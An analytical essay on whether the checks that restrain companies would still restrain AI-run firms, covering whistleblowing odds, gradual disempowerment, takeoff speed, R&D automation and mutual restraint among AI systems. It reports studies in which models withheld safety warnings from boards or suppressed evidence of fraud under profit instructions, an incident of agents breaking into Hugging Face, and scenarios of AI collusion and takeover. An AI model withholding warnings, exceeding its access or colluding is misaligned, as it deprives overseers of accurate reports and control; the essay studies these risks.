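Suppose a chemicals company is illegally dumping toxic waste, and 100 of its 1,000 employees know. If each of the 100 independently has a 3 per cent chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does is about 95 per cent. Real colleagues influence one another, so the true figure might well be lower, but a company can still find it hard to keep a secret even when each employee is unlikely to report it.

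If the company hands its work over to AI in three stages, the safeguards change as follows:

| Safeguard | AI assists staff | AI does most work under human managers | AI manages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff refuse or report wrongdoing | Survives | Much weaker | Gone, unless AI systems do it |
| Managers fear punishment | Survives | Survives, but managers know less | Only directors and owners are left to fear it |
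| Staff and managers want different things | Survives | Survives only among managers | Gone, unless AI systems disagree |
| The firm needs living workers and customers | Survives | Needs customers but few workers | Needs customers only if its sales depend on people |

The optimists' reply is largely right while AI only assists, because the same 100 people still know about the dumping and can go to the police. But AI can already make wrongdoing easier to order. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which people instructed machines to do tasks where cheating paid. People had the machines cheat more when they didn't have to tell them exactly what to do. Similarly, a manager who would never tell an employee to dump waste in a river might tell an AI system to cut disposal costs by a third without asking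 how it will do so.

In the second stage, perhaps only ten managers know about the dumping. If each still has a 3 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that anyone does falls from 95 per cent to 26 per cent. Fear of punishment still deters these ten, perhaps more strongly because fewer people share the blame. But managers can only fear the consequences of things they know about, and they now learn what happens at the plant mostly from AI systems.

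In the third stage, an AI system sets the strategy and arranges the waste disposal, and perhaps nobody at the company knows about the dumping. People downstream may still notice dead fish and complain, so outside checks remain. The law may also require human directors, whom a court could punish. The threat of punishment would deter them from appointing a system they knew to be reckless, but it would do little to prevent a decision they could not have understood.

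A company can reach this outcome without its board deliberately choosing it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes people gradually losing control through a series of small, apparently sensible decisions, each of which saves time or money. Once AI-managed operations set the pace, a company needs more AI just to keep up, and eventually it cannot remove the AI without risking collapse. If the board can stop the AI only by closing the company, it has lost most of its power over the AI.

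Of all the ways companies depend on people, the need for human customers lasts longest. A company that sells shampoo needs people with money to spend, even if it employs no one. But a company that sells solvents to an automated chip factory needs such people only if the factory, or a company further along the supply chain, eventually sells to them.

### Whether AI staff would refuse

Optimists can answer that developers could train AI staff to refuse wrongdoing more reliably than people do. An AI system has no income to lose, and its developer can test it on thousands of invented crimes before selling it. If the chemicals company's AI system had a 90 per cent chance of reporting the dumping in the second stage, the chance of a report from either the system or a manager would be about 93 per cent, nearly as high as with the original staff. But extra copies of the system might not raise this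 figure, because if one copy accepts a bad excuse for the dumping, the others probably will too.

Recent experiments give some idea of how AI systems behave in these roles. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So (2026) tested whether an ordinary business instruction affects what an AI system tells its superiors. Eight language models, each from a different developer, played a financial assistant at a fictional cleaning-products company with $85 million in annual revenue. Each read a document with an ambiguous warning sign and a reassuring comment from one of the company's experts. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters.

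In a third of the trials, the model had no stated objective. In another third, it was instructed to maximise profitability and warned equally against raising routine matters and missing serious ones. The instructions in the remaining third also listed the costs of both mistakes. With three documents and 50 repetitions for each model, there were 3,600 trials in all.

Without the profit instruction, the models recommended telling the board 74.4 per cent of the time. With the simpler version of that instruction, they did so 60.5 per cent of the time, and the share of judgements that simply accepted the expert's reassurance rose by 6.8 percentage points. The models acknowledged the risk in more than 99 per cent of their written reasoning, but they used financial arguments to dismiss it in 36.1 per cent of cases, up from 24.2 per cent. A board that relied on such a system would receive about 14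 fewer warnings per 100 cases and would not know which ones it had missed.

The results varied widely between models. The profit instruction made OpenAI's o4-mini accept the reassurance about 21 percentage points more often, but hardly affected Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or Alibaba's Qwen3. In a small follow-up, the effect on o4-mini fell from about 20 points to 3 when it reasoned for longer. When the danger was unmistakable, such as an immediate fire hazard, every model reported it regardless of its instructions. All eight models date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The differences between models suggest that the bias is avoidable, which supports the optimists' case.

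According to So, the bias is an alignment failure and not mere obedience, because in a separate set of trials an equally forceful instruction about safety changed the models' judgements by only 0.6 points. This inference is shaky, because the company's written policies already required every model to report worrying safety trends to the board, so another such instruction may have added little. The study also had no human comparison group, and human assistants might have held back just as many warnings if their employer had told them to maximise profit.

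Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, tested 16 leading models in an invented scenario and got a more alarming result. Agents assigned to maximise a company's profit suppressed evidence of fraud and violent crime in most runs. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that models always reported an obvious fire hazard, and suggests that their behaviour depends heavily on the details of the situation. Rivasseau also notes that research on misaligned agents has concentrated on risks to the companies that use them. That is unsurprising, because those companies are the developers' customers, and few would pay extra for an agent that might report them.

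AI agents might restrain one another, as colleagues sometimes do. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared small AI consultancies and software teams, made up of agents with different roles, with a single agent using the same model. Ten of the twelve tasks came from cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. One was to plan how a regional bank could raise its profits. It was based on the case of Countrywide Financial, which had raised its profits through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks were to build software that recommends news articles and software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

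The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, scored how well the consultancies' proposals followed Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than organisations on a seven-point scale, though the organisations' plans were better for business. Single agents refused more often, which explained part of the difference, but a gap of 2.27 points remained when the researchers excluded refusals. Human raters also judged the organisations' proposals less ethical.

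The transcripts suggest why. Managing agents divided each job into pieces, and an agent that only searched the web or projected revenue did not consider whether the whole plan was acceptable. When other agents did raise concerns, their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to them. A human company may treat an employee who objects in much the same way, but that employee can contact a journalist.

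With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, the consultancies' ethical disadvantage shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1. It almost disappeared on the sepsis task but was still 0.142 on the news task. The researchers found no general gap for two OpenAI models, but one scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and the other could not reliably send emails in the right format.

The study's published figures imply that switching from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 raised a consultancy's ethics score by about 0.50 and lowered its business score by about 0.58. Another AI model graded the business plans, so the business score doesn't measure real profits, but a firm that cared only about that score would have kept the older model.

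Shen and colleagues also tested 90 differently arranged consultancies, some of which included agents told to ignore ethics. The consultancies with the best combinations of business and ethical results often had all scrupulous or all unscrupulous agents. If this holds more widely, a company that automates has a commercial reason to remove the divided goals that make human firms slow and prone to leaks.

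Training AI staff to refuse therefore looks possible, but the company still chooses which model to use and what to tell it. It can also reword a request and try again. If a system refuses nine times out of ten and, unlike a human employee, forgets each request, the company has a better than even chance of success by the seventh attempt. Developers could make this harder by keeping records of refusals, or by training their systems to report serious crimes as well as refuse to commit them.

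### Institutions that need people

A company with an AI workforce would have little need for human workers, even if the AIs refused to commit any crime. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions tend to look after people partly because people have explicit ways to control them, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot function without people. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers, so each has some reason to keep people healthy and reasonably content even if nobody in charge cares about them. A bureaucracy can also do only what its officials are willing to carry out, and a police officer or benefits clerk may quietly ignore a cruel order.

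AI could remove this dependence without any system trying to seize power. Companies and governments would replace people one job at a time because AI was cheaper, and those that insisted on human oversight would fall behind. As people became less important to the economy, they would also lose influence over politics and culture, which could speed up their replacement. The paper concludes that this loss of influence might become effectively irreversible, and it calls that outcome an existential catastrophe.

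Some evidence comes from rentier states, which depend less on their citizens' work because they live on income such as oil revenue. Many of them treat their citizens badly, though Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy. In an online discussion of the paper, one participant observed that even terribly misaligned governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, and suggested that this is because the governments needed them. This explanation accepts the record that optimists cite, but attributes it to a need for people that AI may remove. Dependence has not always protected people, however. Stalin and Mao both presided over famines that killed millions of the peasants who grew their countries' food.

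### Owners, voters and courts

In his critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages, but points out that some will still own the companies. If an AI system runs a chemicals company, the profits still go to its shareholders, most of whom never knew much about chemicals. He sees no competitive pressure for AI systems to own capital themselves, because an owner can let them maximize profits unsupervised and still collect the proceeds.

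Davidson adds that even if AI systems earned wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of the computing power they run on, leaving them nothing to save. Another participant replied that, by the same reasoning, corporations could never grow. Some companies earn more than their costs and invest the difference, and AI systems might do the same. Davidson also suggests that governments could tax the systems' income at more than 50 per cent, a suggestion that does not depend on how much they earn.

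He concludes that power would become concentrated among a few people, not that everyone would lose it. He guesses that a future in which all humans are disempowered, even though the technical problem of alignment has been solved, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is a serious objection to the paper's broadest claim, but it should not reassure most people, because they own few shares. CLS Blue Sky Blog puts the median American family's directly owned shares at $15,000, which would bring in $750 a year at a return of 5 per cent.

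People without much capital would have to rely on politics. *How to Count AIs* grants that AI-run companies might come to control much of the economy, but argues that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Governments could tax these companies and give the money to people who had lost their jobs. Such taxes might do less damage than taxes on human work, because an AI system may have no clear sense of leisure and so no reason to work less when taxes rise.

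Kulveit replied to Davidson that people can keep formal power after losing real power. His example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that collected customs for medieval kings. Those kings had a lot of say over the taxes and could spend the money. The authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how to use it. Kulveit thinks the head of a large institution often serves it more than controls it. AI systems that faithfully served a government might therefore leave its human leaders to rubber-stamp decisions.

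A reader objected that English kings did not lose power so quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne after he too defied Parliament. Later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to earlier ones. On this reading, the monarchy's history resembles a violent AI takeover followed by a series of surrenders more than it resembles gradual disempowerment. The objection weakens Kulveit's example more than his general point.

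Kulveit notes that owners also depend on a state to enforce their rights. One of the paper's defenders added that this dependence matters more when people cannot work, because a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Davidson does not think the state would become more important, since wages already depend on it and many people would own capital.

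He also asks why the few dozen people who lead the main governments and AI companies would let themselves lose control. If alignment had been solved, they could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. One of the paper's co-authors answered that a leader might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for an AI takeover afterwards. If some leaders accepted such a bargain, others would feel pressure to do the same to avoid falling behind. This is possible, but it requires leaders to keep choosing short-term gain despite clear warnings. The case for disempowerment is much stronger if the advisers are misaligned and don't give those warnings.

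### Whether less control would be worse

Davidson also questions whether people would be worse off if they handed over decisions to AI, since humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned system might govern a country or run a company much better. He compares keeping humans in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions, and thinks that refusing to hand over control to aligned systems could be a grave mistake. Shareholders already give up control in a similar way when they let professional managers run a company.

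*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) removes some of the disagreement by distinguishing dependence on AI from disempowerment. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. On this account, even a temporary loss of control is not in itself disempowerment. People are permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and have no realistic means of regaining it.

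Davidson expects people to notice gradual problems and deal with them as they arise, perhaps with the help of AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. People who saw their incomes and influence disappearing might well interrupt that progress, but they would have to act while they still had the means.

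The chemicals company shows how shareholders could lose those means. Suppose its shareholders discover the dumping in the third stage and want to dismiss the AI system that arranged it. If they can install another system or hire human managers within a few weeks, they have lost little by delegating. But if no human has run such a plant for 20 years, and every other available system behaves in the same way, they can only close the company or keep the system, and they might well keep it even though they own every share.

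## Whether capability gains are gradual and widely shared

People can dismiss an AI manager only if they notice a problem while they are still able to act. Optimists think there will be time for this because AI progress is gradual. But "gradual" can mean that progress comes without large jumps, that it is slow, or that no developer gets far ahead of the others. People often argue for one of these claims and then rely on another.

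### Three meanings of "gradual"

Progress in small steps can still be very fast. Volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project, compete to train a language model in as little time as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) reports that since May 2024 the volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, through 82 separate improvements. The average improvement made training only about 4 per cent faster, but together they made it 33 times faster, equivalent to doubling the speed about every five months.

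In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson describes a case in which advanced AI is two centuries away on average but will arrive all at once, at an unpredictable time. The chance that it arrives next year is then about half a per cent, which he accepts would be high enough to justify preparing now. If it instead comes through many small steps, people can see roughly how far they have got, and arrival next year becomes much less likely.

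A country or a company can get far ahead whether progress is gradual or sudden. Industrialisation took generations, yet Britain and a few other countries gained enough power from it to rule much of the world. The transformer, the design behind most modern language models, was a more sudden advance, but Google's researchers published it in 2017, so their rivals could use it straight away.

The term "slow takeoff" adds to the confusion. AI Impacts quotes Christiano's definition, in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year. The world economy now takes about 15 years to double, which is growth of less than 5 per cent a year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be very fast, though people would get some warning.

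The corporate analogy depends most on the claim that no developer gets far ahead of the others. A company is tolerable partly because everyone outside it combined is much stronger than it is. If one developer's systems could overpower the rest of the world, it would hardly matter that it had built them in small steps. Small steps do make a visible failure before a catastrophe more likely, and slow progress gives legislators time to react. Whether rivals of similar strength would restrain one another is a separate question.

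### Hanson's evidence from history

Hanson thinks that innovation consists mostly of many small improvements. One of his measures is academic citations. In every field, the most-cited papers receive only a fairly small share of the total. He also points to the best locomotives since about 1800, whose speed and energy efficiency rose fairly smoothly, with the biggest jumps making up little of the total gain. Big ideas usually need many small ones to make them work, which smooths progress further. He accepted that AlphaGo was a jump, but thought it was no bigger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

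If AI capability gains are gradual and widely shared, a company that makes a discovery will gain only a little from it, and its rivals will soon make discoveries of their own. The evidence for this pattern is fairly good for ordinary technology. But the citations used as evidence measure how much attention a paper receives, not how much power a discovery gives to someone who keeps it secret.

Hanson's argument about pace draws on two million years of world output, which *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) models as three periods of steady exponential growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 909 years when they lived by farming. The model gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years, and Hanson takes the present figure of about 15 years as a sign that the change from farming is still under way. Growth in each new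 period was more than a hundred times faster than in the one before. If growth sped up by a similar factor again, output would double every one to three weeks. Hanson's revision of December 2000 shortens this to days.

In *AI Risk Again* (2023), Hanson expects another revolution in economic growth within the next few centuries, with AI as the most likely cause. He expects the transition to last about a decade, long enough for ordinary testing to reveal AI systems whose goals differ from their owners'. He grants that a single innovation may have started each of the earlier revolutions. But large parts of the world then grew together, and no tiny part suddenly exterminated the rest.

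Hanson expects the economy to double every few months or faster. His argument relies on this growth being smooth and shared, not slow.

The history is a weak guide to the timing and speed of the next transition. It contains only three periods of growth. The same paper has a second model that fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7, and it puts the next doubling time anywhere from two and a half weeks to four years. The model Hanson prefers suggested 1976 and 1996 as dates for the next transition, and both had passed when he published the figures. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, which looks much too long now that AI systems do a good deal of the research on their successors.

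### Shapira's objection

Liron Shapira, who shares Yudkowsky's worries about AI, doubts that trends like these can settle the matter. In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023), Shapira asks whether a single 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would cause human extinction. To answer, one would work out how much energy the bomb releases and what follows from destroying the region around the city. Nobody would argue that the bomb must be harmless because past changes to the world economy took decades or longer and the bomb would change it in minutes.

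Everyone can see that the trend is irrelevant to the bomb, but only because they already know roughly how bombs work. Shapira argues that people likewise have to understand how advanced AI would work before they can tell whether economic history applies to it. He accepts that past experience can correct a known bias, such as people's tendency to underestimate how long projects will take, but doubts that it can do much more.

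Shapira also compares the present situation to a pile of uranium that is close to sustaining a chain reaction. If each neutron releases 0.99 others on average, the reaction dies out, and less than one ten-thousandth of it remains after 1,000 rounds. With 1.01, it grows about 21,000-fold in the same number of rounds. Someone adding uranium a little at a time would see nothing alarming until just before the reaction began to sustain itself. AI progress might work the same way if each improvement helped produce more than one further improvement of the same size.

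Hanson replied in the comments that Shapira had offered no other basis for estimating how fast AI would improve, only an appeal to uncertainty. He also found part of the argument circular, because a single AI system becomes far more intelligent than all the others only after explosive growth, so its intelligence cannot explain why its owners failed to notice the early growth. Another commenter answered that owners might miss it for ordinary reasons, since companies had no good measure of dangerous abilities and nothing that would automatically stop a training run when a model reached some threshold.

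Shapira is right that a trend cannot rule out a mechanism nobody has seen before. But describing a possible mechanism does not show that it is likely. When Hanson pressed him on speed, Shapira mostly asked why the path to a very capable system should be long.

Hanson's 1998 paper suggests that when one part of the economy grows much faster than the whole, as often happens, the size of the whole economy almost always ends up slowing it. An AI company depends on others for chips, electricity and paying customers. Shapira thinks a superintelligent system could build its own very productive economy from scratch. Hanson and Shapira therefore disagree about how long AI progress will depend on everyone else, and we cannot work that out from growth figures for the age of farming.

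### Inventing a technology and using it

A different argument for gradual change would hold even if AI research became extremely fast. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) distinguish invention, which produces new AI methods, from innovation, which turns them into products, and diffusion, in which people adopt those products. They think AI affects society mainly through diffusion, which has taken decades for earlier technologies of this kind.

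The optimists' main example of gradual gains is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power did little for productivity. Installing it didn't save factory owners much. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained people. Each industry had to work out these changes by trial and error, because nobody could invent them in a laboratory.

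AI meets similar obstacles. Much of a company's knowledge is not written down, so an AI system cannot read it. People also have to test slowly where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero played chess against itself and became better than any human within a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and better data, but this took more than 20 years because developers could not test unsafe cars on public roads at full scale.

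Laboratory tests can also mislead. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In use, it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods might improve suddenly, and that AI systems doing AI research might speed up this improvement without limit. They say this would not change their conclusion, because the benefits and risks come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it.

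This argument is strong on jobs and productivity but weaker on loss of control. In the July incident that led California to sue OpenAI, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. They could do this without any hospital or factory first reorganising to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running an agent inside a company is a kind of deployment. But then some deployment happens almost as soon as a model exists, however slowly customers adopt it.

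Slow diffusion may also make gains less widely shared. If most firms need 20 years to make good use of AI and its developer needs a month, the developer has an advantage until the others catch up. An optimist who relies on both slow diffusion and shared gains has to explain why this advantage would stay small. Narayanan and Kapoor regard concentrated power as a danger, and part of their answer is a policy of resilience and decentralisation.

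### AI systems that help to build AI

Diffusion might be very fast in AI research, because the people who invent the systems are also their first users. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host, explains the resulting worry about recursive self-improvement (RSI) in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026). If a company hands much of its research to its AI, the next model arrives sooner. That model does more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still, and people have less time to check each model before it helps build the next.

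Suppose a company needs 12 months to develop a model, and each new model halves the time needed for the next. The company then produces five models in just over 23 months. In theory, it could produce any number of further models before the end of the 24th month. This example does not require a single great discovery, so it is compatible with much of Hanson's evidence about small steps.

But research usually gets harder as people make the easier discoveries. Suppose each model makes research 1.3 times faster, but the next model takes 1.5 times as much work. The gaps between models then grow from 12 months to about 14 and then 16. If the next model takes only 1.2 times as much work, the gaps shrink to about 11 months and then 10. A modest difference in how quickly research gets harder therefore determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. In its online series *Notes*, METR, a nonprofit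 that evaluates AI models, summarizes a July 2026 paper that models whether this feedback could sustain itself.

AI may also speed up only some of the work. If programming takes up half of a company's research time and AI makes programming 12 times faster, the company's research becomes only about 1.8 times faster. Even if programming took no time, the research could at most double in speed, because people would still have to do the other half. This limit disappears if AI systems learn to do the other half too.

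### What a three-month lead is worth

The pace of progress also determines how much a lead matters. If capability doubles at a steady rate, a developer's advantage over a rival is 2 raised to the power of its lead divided by the doubling time:

| Capability doubles every | Three-month lead | Nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
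| 3 months | 2 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 512 times |

The gap in capability between two AI companies can grow even if one stays exactly three months behind the other and neither makes a sudden discovery. Suppose each company doubles its capability every year until it reaches the level at which its AI systems take over the research, and every month after that. When the leader reaches that level, it is 1.2 times as capable as its rival. Three months later, when the rival reaches it, the leader is 8 times as capable.

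This matters for Hanson's argument because his own trend implies very short doubling times. If AI systems doubled in capability every two weeks, the doubling time his 1998 paper projects for the economy, a three-month lead would make the leader about 90 times as capable as its rivals. Hanson can answer that leads would shrink as progress got faster, because rivals could also copy discoveries more quickly. But even if capability doubled only once a month, a rival would have to stay within about eight days of the leader to keep the gap below a factor of 1.2.

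But a factor of 8 may matter less than it seems. If it means that the leader can run eight times as many copies of a similar system, the leader resembles a company with eight times its rival's staff. Such a company gets much more done, but in Miles's model of group ability its best idea is only somewhat better. Many large companies have eight times as many employees as their competitors, and none has overpowered a government. The lead is more dangerous if the leader's AI system can do things that the rival's cannot do at all.

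### The pace of progress in 2026

The best evidence on self-improvement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. METR spent 11 weeks investigating inside Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models' scores on an index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

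Overall, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's reservations that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion.

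Readers also have to take much on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it could help other developers move faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's staff disagreed about some of the findings.

This weakens the claim that progress is slow, and it shows that AI systems have already begun to speed up AI research. It does not yet show a runaway process. At twice the old pace, a three-month lead gives the same advantage that a six-month lead used to give. If capability had been doubling every 12 months, the advantage from a three-month lead would rise from 1.2 times to 1.4, and even at the top of METR's range it would reach only 1.7. Doubling every month instead of every year would require progress to become 12 times faster.

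In informal polls, Anthropic employees reported that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence and pointed out that speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports 8 times as many lines of code per engineer per day, but says that this almost certainly overstates the true gain.

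METR had also found AI systems much less impressive at one piece of real research. According to The Decoder, METR had six models try to improve the NanoGPT speedrun, starting from a version that volunteers had already optimised heavily and spending up to $10,000 on each run. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1 and 1.5 per cent, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no improvement that held up when checked. People needed about $2,500 for each 1 per cent, so even the best models were cost-effective only for small improvements. This supports the view that research gets harder, but newer models succeeded where older ones failed, and developers have built stronger models since.

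OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) provides different evidence, about the training stage in which a model learns to predict text. It tracks how well OpenAI's models predict the company's own code, using log-perplexity, where a lower number means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's uncertainty about each next piece of text was equivalent to a choice among about 2.7 equally likely options, and GPT-4's to a choice among about 2.5.

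Scores then barely moved for almost three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, as the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Models improved during that time through other methods, such as training to reason at length. In 2026 the scores began to fall steeply. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and OpenAI admits it measured the scores on a fairly small amount of data.

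OpenAI attributes most of the recent acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation. This is weaker evidence of self-improvement than the findings at Anthropic, though OpenAI says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models.

Even if a company's measurements improve smoothly, its models may gain important new abilities quite suddenly. OpenAI writes that a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that nobody could have known beforehand that this would happen at that score. With Hanson's locomotives, by contrast, an engine that was 5 per cent faster could only pull a train about 5 per cent faster.

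Other measures give mixed results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* (2026) compared four and found that three began rising faster around the time developers introduced reasoning models. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools, rose at a constant rate.

Another possible jump came in the two months between the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that the length of task a model could finish half the time, measured by how long people take, rose from about 12 hours to 87. It bases this estimate on an index of benchmark scores rather than a direct test. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that Mythos was a single case, and that an unusually large increase in computing power might explain it. Such an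 increase would be hard to repeat, but the gain would still be a jump, and a rival without the money could not match it quickly.

### Unreleased models

The public can compare only the models that companies release. METR's investigation covered three newer Anthropic models, which finished training between July and October 2026 and were better than any model the public had seen. Including unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9 times. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could have argued that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

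Unreleased models also make it hard to tell who is ahead. Suppose two companies' public models have identical scores, but one company has an internal model a month more advanced and the other has one four months more advanced. The second company has a three-month lead that no public test can reveal. OpenAI's data include an internal model that predicts text better than GPT-6.2, the strongest released OpenAI model in the comparison. Close public scores would therefore support, but not establish, the claim that nobody is far ahead.

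There is some evidence that followers can catch up. Todd notes that Anthropic's revenue has caught up with OpenAI's, although OpenAI started earlier. Revenue is only a rough guide to capability, but a company far behind in capability would probably struggle to win so many customers. Employees also move between companies and take what they know with them.

Secrecy makes capability gains less widely shared. Narayanan and Kapoor see signs that AI companies are sharing less of their research than before. Anthropic's redactions suggest that it has knowledge its rivals lack and could use. The transformer spread quickly because Google published it, but a company that made a similar discovery today might keep it secret for as long as it could.

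### How fast people are adopting AI

Narayanan and Kapoor get better support from the figures on adoption than from the figures on research. They cite a study in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so little that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those numbers are old, but they show why counting users can make diffusion look faster than it is.

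A high test score is also a poor guide to how useful a system is at work. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study of code that AI agents wrote for a well-known programming benchmark. The code passed the benchmark's automatic tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of it.

Programming may nevertheless be an exception to slow diffusion. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025. Users of its own agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. They chose to use the tool, so they are hardly typical workers, but half a working week is far more than the occasional use that made the 2024 figures low.

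This exception is a problem for optimists because programming is the work that AI companies most need for building better models. A programmer can often test an AI system's code within minutes, while hospitals have good reason to spend years testing a new system before using it with patients. An AI company can also use its best model for research as soon as training ends, months before anyone else can.

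## Whether many AI systems would keep one another in check

Even if no AI developer gets far ahead, rivals protect the public only if they act against one another. A company that set out to do enormous harm would have to contend with competitors, suppliers and governments about as capable as itself. Optimists expect AI systems to face similar opposition. Hanson thinks each strong system will exist alongside many others of similar ability, which could help people catch it if it turned to crime. This might work even if every system were far more capable than any person.

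### What mutual restraint requires

Suppose a drug company hides evidence that its best-selling medicine damages the heart. A competitor may well expose it. The competitor wants those sales for itself, it can afford the laboratory tests and the lawyers, its chemists can recognise the damage, and it will earn more by publishing the results than by keeping quiet. AI systems could restrain one another in this way if they met four conditions:

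- They have different goals, so that one system's success is not also a success for the rest.
- They are of comparable strength, so that no system can simply defeat or ignore the others.
- They can notice one another's misconduct.
- They have a reason to act against misconduct instead of joining in.

Companies do not always meet these conditions either. Members of a price-fixing cartel are rivals of similar size who know what the others are doing, but nobody complains because they all profit from the price-fixing. Competition authorities often break cartels by not punishing the first member to confess, which gives each member a reason to inform on the rest.

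Whether AI systems will be of comparable strength depends on how large a lead one developer can gain. But small leads would not be enough for the systems to keep one another in check if they shared goals, could not see what the others were doing, or preferred to help one another.

### Soldiers and coups

A commenter on Jenner and Treutlein's reply to Grace questioned their expectation that AI systems will eventually be able to overpower everyone. The commenter argued that the strength this requires keeps rising, because people will get better at controlling AI systems and can use some of them to restrain others.

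The commenter compared AI systems to soldiers. No soldier today could seize even a small city alone, although weapons have made each soldier steadily more powerful. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers, and a modern force could probably do it with far fewer. By the same argument, a single soldier should eventually be able to take over the world. But a coup requires a large part of the army, and many coups fail because their leaders have to rely on people who are breaking their own oaths by joining. The commenter therefore thought the main question was whether AI systems would collude by default, and added that making them more cooperative might make things better or worse.

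One of the two authors answered that collusion becomes fairly likely at some point, but that it may not be the most important question. If progress were fast enough, one system could outgrow the others before they could restrain it. People could also lose influence gradually without collusion, even if every AI system obeyed the law as far as anyone could tell. Mutual restraint would not help in that case, because no system would be doing anything another could report.

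The commenter was not sure that this would be worse than the present. Large companies already outwit their customers sometimes, but people who buy a bad product because of clever marketing are still much better off than people were in the Stone Age. The author replied that the benefits might rise and then fall, because companies that pursue profit a little harder may serve people better, but companies that pursue it with superhuman skill may serve them worse. AI systems could also protect people from manipulative advertising, but neither side claimed to know whether the protection would keep up with the manipulation. The example of the soldiers is therefore a good reply to fears of a sudden coup but a weak reply to fears of gradual disempowerment.

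### Copies of one model

The comparison also assumes that soldiers decide independently. Suppose a general needs 50 officers for a coup, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of informing on the plot. The chance that nobody informs is only about 8 per cent. If the general could instead recruit 50 copies of one AI model that all decided alike, that chance would be 95 per cent.

Real copies would probably fall somewhere in between. They receive different instructions, see different information and vary somewhat by chance, so a few might inform on the others even if most did not.

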